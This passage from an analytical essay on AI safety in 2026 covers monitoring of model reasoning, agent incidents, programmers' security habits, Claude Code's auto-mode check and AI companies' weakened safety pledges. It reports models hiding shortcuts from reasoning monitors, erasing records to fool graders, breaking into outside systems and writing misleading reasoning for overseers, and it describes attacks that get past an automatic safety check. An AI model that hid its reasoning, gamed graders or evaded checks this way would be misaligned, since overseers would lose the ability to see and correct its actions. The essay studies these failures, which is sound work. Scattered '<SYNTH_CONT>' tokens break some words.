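Companies could shorten these delays by reading more of what their models write while working. A mistake at Google shows how a developer can damage that source of information. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

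A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the shortcut, which may lower its score on the task, or by taking the shortcut without writing about it, which doesn't. So the penalty partly trained the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. The number of shortcuts mentioned there fell by more than half, but that overstated the improvement, because a person relying on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the change and more than one in three after it.

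Google noticed the mistake and cited it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was one accidental run, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models, but the mechanism is more general. If developers repeatedly train away the failures that a monitor catches, the remaining failures will tend to be those it misses. Shah's argument holds only if developers can correct a fault without losing their ability to see the next one.

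OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning while also adding training rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour. If those rewards depend on what a model writes about its plans, they could make the monitoring less useful.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly and are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It adds that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most remaining misalignment. In October, METR published an outside review of the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July.

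In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that the company had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

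An independent reviewer agreed that the risk was low, but for a reason that weakens as models become more capable. Good safeguards would have been a more lasting reason. METR's doubts about the methods also mean that a future report could still conclude that the risk is low after it has risen.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a November review of a different danger, the automation of AI research. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. A threshold provides little early warning if experts still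 can't agree months later whether a model has crossed it.

Cotra thinks the difficulty is not limited to one company. There is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on such tests.

### Caught in time, or late and by luck

People who expect developers to fix problems as they appear can point to much of this record. Every known failure was discovered before it did large-scale, irreversible damage. The agents left enough evidence for OpenAI to reconstruct their actions almost minute by minute. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. One company's disclosure led another to find its own failures within three days. Both companies published embarrassing details, invited outside investigators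 and changed their procedures.

The break-ins happened in tests where the companies had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this reading, developers got a clear warning in an artificial setting, with fairly little damage.

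The way the agents were stopped is less reassuring. Hugging Face's own security team stopped the break-in there, the public software registry's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package, and a spam filter caught the murder tip. Anthropic's research model stopped by itself, but it usually continued when researchers re-ran the case, and Anthropic said the model's good behaviour may have been "a lucky outcome". Anthropic might not have searched its records in July if OpenAI had kept quiet, which supports the case for requiring disclosure by law.

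OpenAI's own security tool raised the alert on 19 July, before its staff knew of any link to Hugging Face. Luck was therefore not the only reason OpenAI learned of its failure, and its staff would probably have found the runaway agents that week anyway. But OpenAI had noticed in June that its agents were misusing the package store, and a quicker decision then might have prevented the break-in.

The record on concealment is also less reassuring than Anthropic's four cases suggest. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating from an automatic grader. The attempts did not change the logs that graders and monitors ultimately see, the models wrote about them openly, and there was little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers.

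On balance, the evidence from 2026 supports Shah's claim that smaller failures come before disastrous ones, at least for agents about as capable as that year's. It gives much less support to the idea that developers will notice the smaller failures promptly or understand them the first time. It provides little information about agents skilled enough to leave no useful records, which Yudkowsky and Soares mainly worry about.

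### What the next incidents could show

The optimistic reading would be much stronger if delays fell from months to hours and developers' own monitors found failures before the victims did. Pre-release tests would also have to start predicting the kinds of misbehaviour that later appear in use. One check will come when Anthropic restores live internet access to its evaluations. If persistence is rare in those evaluations, even on tasks unlike those used in retraining, the company will have fixed more than the cases it found.

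It would be a bad sign if the same fault kept returning in new settings after developers thought they had fixed it, or if most discoveries still came from victims and searches of old records. Attempts to deceive human reviewers, not just automatic graders, would be worse. So would a sudden jump from minor incidents to one that people could barely contain, because Shah's argument depends on incidents of intermediate severity coming first. If outside evaluators working inside the companies began finding serious failures that staff had missed, that would strengthen the case for requiring such access by law.

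The number of reported incidents is, by itself, a poor guide to how often agents fail. It can rise because companies look harder and disclose more. For example, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune. The number can fall because agents behave better or because they have become better at avoiding notice.

Developers can partly separate these explanations by planting violations in their own systems and counting how many their monitors catch. Suppose a company finds two serious incidents in a year. If its monitors catch 90% of planted violations, the true number is probably close to two. If they catch 20%, it is probably around ten. These estimates may be too low, because testers can only plant the kinds of failure they have thought of, and an agent trying to avoid detection may be harder to catch than the planted cases.

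## What programmers do about safety when nobody requires it

In most software, applying a known safety fix is up to a programmer who has a task to finish and may have heard nothing about safety from the client or manager. Password storage is a good test of whether programmers apply such fixes unasked, because the fix is well known and takes only a few hours. If they leave it out, there is less reason to expect them to add safeguards to agents without being asked, since those safeguards are newer and harder to get right.

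A website's programmers should run each user's password through a hash function, a calculation that is very hard to reverse, and store only the result. If the site stores readable passwords, anyone who steals the database has them all. Adding random text, called a salt, to each password before hashing it forces a thief to crack the passwords one at a time.

### Students and freelancers

For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues paid 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn to spend up to eight hours writing the registration page of a social network. They told ten of the students that the study was about the usability of Java tools, and none of those ten secured the passwords. They asked the other ten to store the passwords securely. Four of these met the standard for a secure solution (at least 6 points out of 7), one just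 missed it, two used weak methods and three did nothing to protect them.

Ignorance does not explain why students left the passwords unprotected. Two of the four successful students had rated their own knowledge of password storage at 2 out of 7, while one student who claimed a 7 stored the passwords unprotected. In an earlier trial of the experiment, some students who had not secured the passwords went back and fixed their code after reading the exit survey's questions on the subject.

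Half the students also worked with Spring, a set of programming tools with a ready-made function for storing passwords safely. Three of the five Spring users in the prompted group used the function and met the standard, while none of the five in the other group used it.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues then extended the study to 40 students. Only two of the 20 unprompted students attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 prompted ones. Many students said they would have been more careful for a real employer. So for *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had lost its developer, and hired 43 freelancers to finish its photo-sharing site.

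The freelancers did somewhat better than the students, though the difference could be chance. Excluding one freelancer who suspected the job was a study, 13 of the 21 whose job description asked for security hashed the passwords in their first submission, as did 4 of the 21 whose description didn't. When a freelancer delivered readable passwords, the researchers asked for secure storage. They did this 18 times, and 12 of those freelancers then hashed the passwords. The median time to send a new version was a little over three hours. One freelancer took ten minutes and called the job "a piece of cake", and another wanted an extra 20 euros.

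Several freelancers thought it was the client's job to specify security. One wrote, "I cannot find it in requirements." Freelancers also seem to have priced security as extra work. At 100 euros, 12 of 18 accepted the job when the description left security out, but only 11 of 31 when it was included. Doubling the fee led more freelancers to accept the secure version but did not significantly improve the first submissions, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

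Asking for security got more freelancers to try, but many of them did so badly. Only 11 of the 43 final submissions were secure by the 2017 study's standard. Eight freelancers had used Base64, which only rewrites text in other characters, so anyone can reverse it. One of them thought the result was "very tough to decrypt". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also found developers who stored passwords insecurely while believing that they followed best practice.

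The researchers had deliberately accepted any stored password that looked hashed, as a client who knew nothing about security might. A law that requires companies to monitor their agents could have the same problem if officials can't tell a good monitor from a bad one. Password storage is easier to judge than agent monitoring, because experts already agree on what a good solution looks like.

### Reading a code of ethics

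A profession could try to make its members more conscientious instead of specifying every safeguard. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations, such as finding a serious fault or handling users' data. About half saw the code first, which made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions among students or professionals.

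This is weaker evidence against ethics codes than it may sound. The researchers told the comparison group that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment mostly tested whether an ethics code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. It was also too small to detect modest effects, and people may act differently when a manager is waiting for their work.

One of the 11 situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, but 12 of the other 44 had. Among the professionals, 42 of 105 were willing, and only one mentioned the scandal. Students who follow the news may already be more careful, so hearing about the scandal may not have changed anyone's mind. Still, the result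 fits Shah's hope that people learn from visible failures. A developer may learn more from the Hugging Face break-in than from a list of principles.

### Approving what agents do

Programmers who use agents often have to operate safeguards that somebody else built. One example is the permission requests that Claude Code originally made by default, which Timothy Lee got tired of answering. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue".

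Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, across a large number of users, that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step beforehand to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

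Users' interruptions of Claude are not good evidence that people are watching for danger, though many users may be. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the most common reasons people gave Claude for interrupting. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were mostly trying to get the task done properly.

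People also supervise agents less closely on harder tasks. Among businesses and programmers who connect to Claude through their own software, a person was involved in some way in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Overall, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so people could still undo most mistakes at that time.

By August, there was more direct evidence on whether asking users for approval works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, though this proves little because most requests are harmless. The company also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about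 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers may have been more careless than usual because none of their own code was at risk. But people can be critical when a question seems worth answering. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work. People may therefore pay more attention to a safeguard that requires a few real decisions than to one that requires hundreds of trivial ones.

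### What agent companies publish

Someone choosing an agent will usually find little published evidence of its safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and invited the companies to correct it. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23.

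An agent may have the tools and permissions to delete a database, which a model that only answers questions can't do. Tests of the model alone can miss failures that come from combining it with those tools and permissions.

Some companies may run tests and keep the results private, so the index measures openness better than safety, but what they choose to publish is still informative. Half of the agents were covered by some general safety framework, and all but five had documented compliance with established standards, mostly for data security and privacy. Business customers commonly ask for this documentation before they buy, but few customers yet ask for a safety evaluation of an agent. Several companies that let customers build their own agents also leave them to set up most of the safeguards.

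### Twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered staff to double output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the product. In early 2025, the average active developer proposed 21 changes a month. By April 2026, ten months after the order, the figure was 44. Individual developers' use of AI tools accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase, and the study could not determine how much of the rest was due to AI.

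The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best response. The revert rate therefore leaves out security holes that nobody has found, failures that staff fixed with another patch, and code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

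The share of the company's changes that any person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of changes had roughly tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9). Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%. They may have caught as much as people would have, but He and colleagues had no direct measure of that.

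*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed them. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%, so agents seem to have worsened an existing habit of skipping review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by people and AI in the open-source projects it studied closed without explicit review. Many of these changes came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and they went through faster than changes from core members.

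Programmers in all of these studies tended to do what somebody had specified, measured or made easy. The freelancers wrote working registration pages because the client asked for them. The software company counted merged changes and got twice as many, but it had no target for human review. Claude Code's users could approve a command with one keystroke, but understanding it took effort.

A request in the job description more than tripled the number of freelancers who protected the passwords at first. This gives little reason to expect safeguards to appear unprompted, but it suggests that modest pressure can work. Both people who want safety rules and people who think demanding customers will be enough can cite this result. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, which employ people whose whole job is safety.

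### Safeguards that come switched on

A tool can also apply a safeguard even if its user doesn't think of it. The freelancers who chose a hash function called bcrypt got a salt automatically, though this protection depended on their choosing bcrypt. Of the 17 who used functions that neither added a salt nor required one, only three added their own.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a separate automatic check examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

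In the test with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught six commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. The check did not get worse as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment.

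All of this comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, but the company also published some of the weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised attacks to get past the check, which still missed 7% of them after improvements. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and the user may be tired of answering by then. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

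Claude Code's earlier default of asking about every action was also meant to be safe, but users worked around it. By June, 62% of them had switched off the permission checks at some point or told it to stop asking about a type of command. Auto mode is more likely to last because it saves work. Business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes, though they may be keener users anyway. Users would probably resist a safeguard that slowed them down by 25%, as they did the old prompts, however well it worked.

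Nearly all the agents in the index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a safeguard trained into those models by default would reach many products at once. But auto mode is part of Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds a different agent on Claude has to supply its own check. Relying on defaults also lets a few companies decide which safeguards millions of users have, and they can later weaken those safeguards or switch them off.

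## Whether AI companies keep their safety promises

Most large AI companies have published voluntary safety commitments, which no law requires them to keep. If they reliably kept these promises, people could expect many safeguards without new rules. So far, the leading companies have mostly added the promised safeguards they could manage, and have rewritten the promises that might have forced them to stop work. But in 2026 Anthropic delayed a model even though no promise required it to.

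### What a frontier safety policy contains

The promises that matter most for control appear in frontier safety policies. Each policy describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, called capability thresholds. The company explains how it will test for them and promises to have certain safeguards in place before a model passes a threshold. The policies are meant to make companies decide what is too dangerous before they have a finished model to sell.

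Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. One threshold in it covered models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic would have to block dangerous questions and answers and better protect the model's weights against theft.

Thresholds for loss of control are harder to test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), a model passes the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as passed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible reason. To judge that, its staff have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

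METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Eight of the policies included conditions for halting development. All 12 included terms for updating the policy, so those eight companies could later change their commitments to halt.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used that right in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause the training of more capable models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed the decision on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

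The old policy led Anthropic to turn on its stricter safeguards against weapons-related misuse in May 2025, even though the company wasn't sure the models had passed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months.

But the tests were much less decisive than Anthropic had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this was unlikely when its own staff could not agree that a model had crossed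 one.

The later thresholds also called for safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. For example, the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem rather than defining its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet.

The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own safety targets are now public goals, "not hard commitments". In exchange, it has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review it.

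Anthropic still makes a weaker promise to pause. If it has or will soon have a model that passes the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Competitors are close behind, so this could happen quickly, and the promise would end when competition is most intense.

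In a narrow sense Anthropic did not break its word, because it had always said that its policy would change and it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher thresholds. But the company now describes the old promise as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Someone who believed that promise in 2023, and perhaps took a job at Anthropic because of it, has good reason to feel let down.

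In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the policy change as a question of trust. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky joined Anthropic after it made those commitments.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI originally promised not to release any model that it rated above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it updated this policy to allow the release of "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the same update added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, and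 dropped tests of how well models persuade people, a category in which OpenAI's models had already reached "medium" risk.

Some of these changes are easy to defend. A model's ability to copy itself or hide what it can do matters more for control than its ability to persuade, and a flat ban on releasing anything above "medium" applies however good a company's safeguards are. The clause about competitors is harder to defend because it weakens the promise when a company would most want to break it.

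OpenAI's policy faced a serious test in August 2026, when the company found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required stricter isolation and monitoring for work involving Astra, and paused much of that work until it could meet the new standard. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had passed the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

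This is roughly how a safety policy should work. OpenAI tested its model, admitted that the model had reached the most dangerous category and accepted extra burdens as a result. But it also announced that it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, now that its models were reaching the limits imagined when the policy was written (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The new rules may well be stricter. By late September, OpenAI thought developers should have to document the safety of every large reinforcement learning run, the stage that rewards models for high scores, before continuing it. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases, which are structured arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

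Outsiders also struggle to tell who at a company is responsible for keeping its promises. The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological risks and hacking. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety. The reorganisation may have changed very little, but outsiders can't easily check.

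Google's safety policy has become stricter in several ways. Google published three versions between May 2024 and September 2025, and a fourth in April 2026. The newest *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds thresholds that apply before a risk becomes severe. One covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. Google also raised its security standard to protect better against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals.

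*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the blog of the research institute GovAI, welcomes both changes but finds the stealth threshold vague. It also points out that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its own teams disagree. Google requires some safeguards only when it deploys a model. It can keep developing a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research without first showing that those safeguards are good enough, as long as the weights are secure.

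Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, takes its competitors into account. When it judges whether people could misuse a model, it considers whether similar models with few safeguards are already available. This makes sense, since blocking a criminal's question achieves little if another company's model will answer it. The comparison makes less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled agent adds to the danger from the first. Google seems to recognise this, and leaves the comparison out when it decides whether its safeguards against misaligned models are good enough.

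For security, however, Google can accept a lower standard if others apply the same standard to similar models. If several companies adopted that rule, one careless competitor could lower the standard for all of them. This would resemble the 2013 race model, in which competition can lead every team to take less care.

### How outsiders score the companies

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against a detailed marking scheme. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. For protecting weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

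A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so their true record is probably better than their scores. But a promise does little to reassure people who can't check whether the company has kept it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published one, which was the easiest part of the promise. None of the 12 was Chinese. The companies had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic's decision to make its pause depend on competitors is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

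The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and a scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. America's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

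The grades were worst for existential safety, the area closest to loss of control. No company scored above a D+, and six of the nine got an F. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and the grades depend on its panel's judgement, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades.

The index covers many practices besides keeping promises, so a company can do well on it while withdrawing an important promise. The reviewers concluded that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. An earlier edition had already found a gap between what companies promised and what they did, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*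 (Cumming, 2025).

### Delays that cost something

Publishing a safety policy takes little effort, so what companies have given up for safety is more informative. The clearest case is the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company was prepared to wait longer if necessary.

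Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It adopted its 14-day wait as an experiment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the first group came from teams that train models or run them for users.

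How much the delay hurt Anthropic is unclear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it would be half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have liked something else in the announcement, or thought that a more secure model would be worth more.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training during the pause. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the pause as cover. The transfer of staff away from building the next product makes it less likely that the pause is purely for publicity. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could settle the question if they have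 enough access and the company lets them publish their findings.

The delay postpones dangerous capabilities much less than it postpones Anthropic's schedule. Lifland and the AI Futures Project give a median estimate of two to three days, because other research at the company continues. The actual effect is probably slightly larger than their model's estimate. They expect more from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress. But Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, so it would be fairer to judge the six-week delay by whether the company has achieved those by January.

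OpenAI took comparable steps in August. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The monitoring may be a better sign of commitment than the pauses, because the expense is ongoing. However, OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and after Astra had shown signs of passing a threshold, whereas Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay.

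Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers have shown no public sign of a comparable delay, though they may have held back models without announcing it. Google must also give something up to meet its stricter security standard. But the two companies that have visibly slowed down also scored highest on the index, and a safeguard that only the most careful companies adopt doesn't cover the developers people should worry about most.

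Anthropic's delay weakens one argument for dropping its promise to pause. In early 2026, according to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down on its own, though only for six weeks.

### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on debates inside both companies, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these were safe to release. In internal tests, the models had been hard or even impossible to contain. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning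 or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or that they no longer understood how serious the risks were.

More than two dozen people is a lot for a report of this kind, and some of them have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But they were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their fear about profit is also a prediction rather than an account of a promise executives have already broken. Anthropic's delay and release pause are some evidence against that prediction, but the harder decision will come if the models are still unsafe in January and a competitor is about to release something better.

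One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would stop customers from misusing them, but promises about releases would then cover much less of the danger, because agents inside an AI company can reach valuable systems and help build their successors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Why safety changes wait

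Shah gives a technical reason, rather than greed, for why companies are slow to improve safety. He told Wiblin that Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini, its main model, and run it on a single system. The result has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, refusing dangerous requests, working in many languages and running quickly enough to be affordable. These requirements interact, so a change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else, and the company has to check for this before making the change.

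A good idea may go unimplemented for months even if nobody opposes it. Shah says his team mostly knows what it needs to do but has trouble getting it done. Over the past year or two, the team has increasingly needed people who will build the obvious safeguard instead of looking for an ideal one to write a paper about.

Shah thinks people outside the companies should treat them as apathetic rather than hostile. He believes the companies care, since Google DeepMind pays for a safety team that nobody forces it to have, but everyone is busy. He thinks an outsider who wants a change should specify exactly what the company needs to do and show that it won't damage anything else the company cares about. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, did something like this with its work on monitoring untrustworthy models, which Shah names as the most useful outside research for his team.

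This is good advice for researchers, and it fits the programmers who left out password protection until somebody asked for it. Apathy explains why safeguards never get built, but not why Anthropic decided to remove its promise to pause. The company gave competition as a reason.

### Promises that a company can revise

Shah doesn't think companies should make binding commitments, because researchers keep changing their minds about which actions are best. He defines a commitment as a decision to take some future action and not to reconsider it.

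His example is pretraining data. A few years ago, many safety researchers wanted models to be trained on more alignment research, so that they could help with it later. Many now want to filter that research out, because it may teach a model to imitate the malicious AI systems it describes, and a misaligned model could learn from it how people plan to catch such models. A company that had bound itself to the original idea would now be making its models less safe. An Anthropic board member used the same image of the mast to defend the company's new policy.

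Critics can reply that a promise is useful mainly when keeping it is inconvenient, since a company doesn't need a written policy to pause when pausing is easy. If the company can change its policy whenever competitors are "blazing ahead", as an Anthropic executive put it, outsiders have to predict what it will want to do then, just as they would if it had promised nothing. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support this reply. OpenAI relaxed its release limit and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as their models became more capable, which is when those promises were supposed to start mattering.

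Shah's example is a promise about a method, and methods do go out of date. Anthropic's promise to pause allowed any safeguards that worked and only ruled out going ahead without them. New research could show that a particular filter is useless, but it is hard to imagine research showing that a company should train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, except by showing that somebody worse would otherwise do it first. Anthropic largely relied on that argument to justify the change. Still, its trouble with the biology tests supports Shah to some extent, since even a promise about results needs a reliable test for when it applies.

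A company could keep the freedom to change its methods while making it harder to lower its standards, for instance by announcing any weakening of its policy several months before it takes effect. That would give employees, customers and lawmakers time to object. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. These checks are better than none, but everyone involved is part of the company's own structure.

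Shah would put more effort into outside expert oversight, and Anthropic also writes that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. An outside body could hold a company to its standard when competitors are catching up. That body would need enough expertise to let the company abandon a bad method quickly, or it would recreate the problem Shah wants to avoid.

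## How quickly governments respond to dangerous technology

A government would probably have to create any outside body with real power over AI companies. Governments have taken from a few years to half a century to deal with technologies that experts knew were dangerous.

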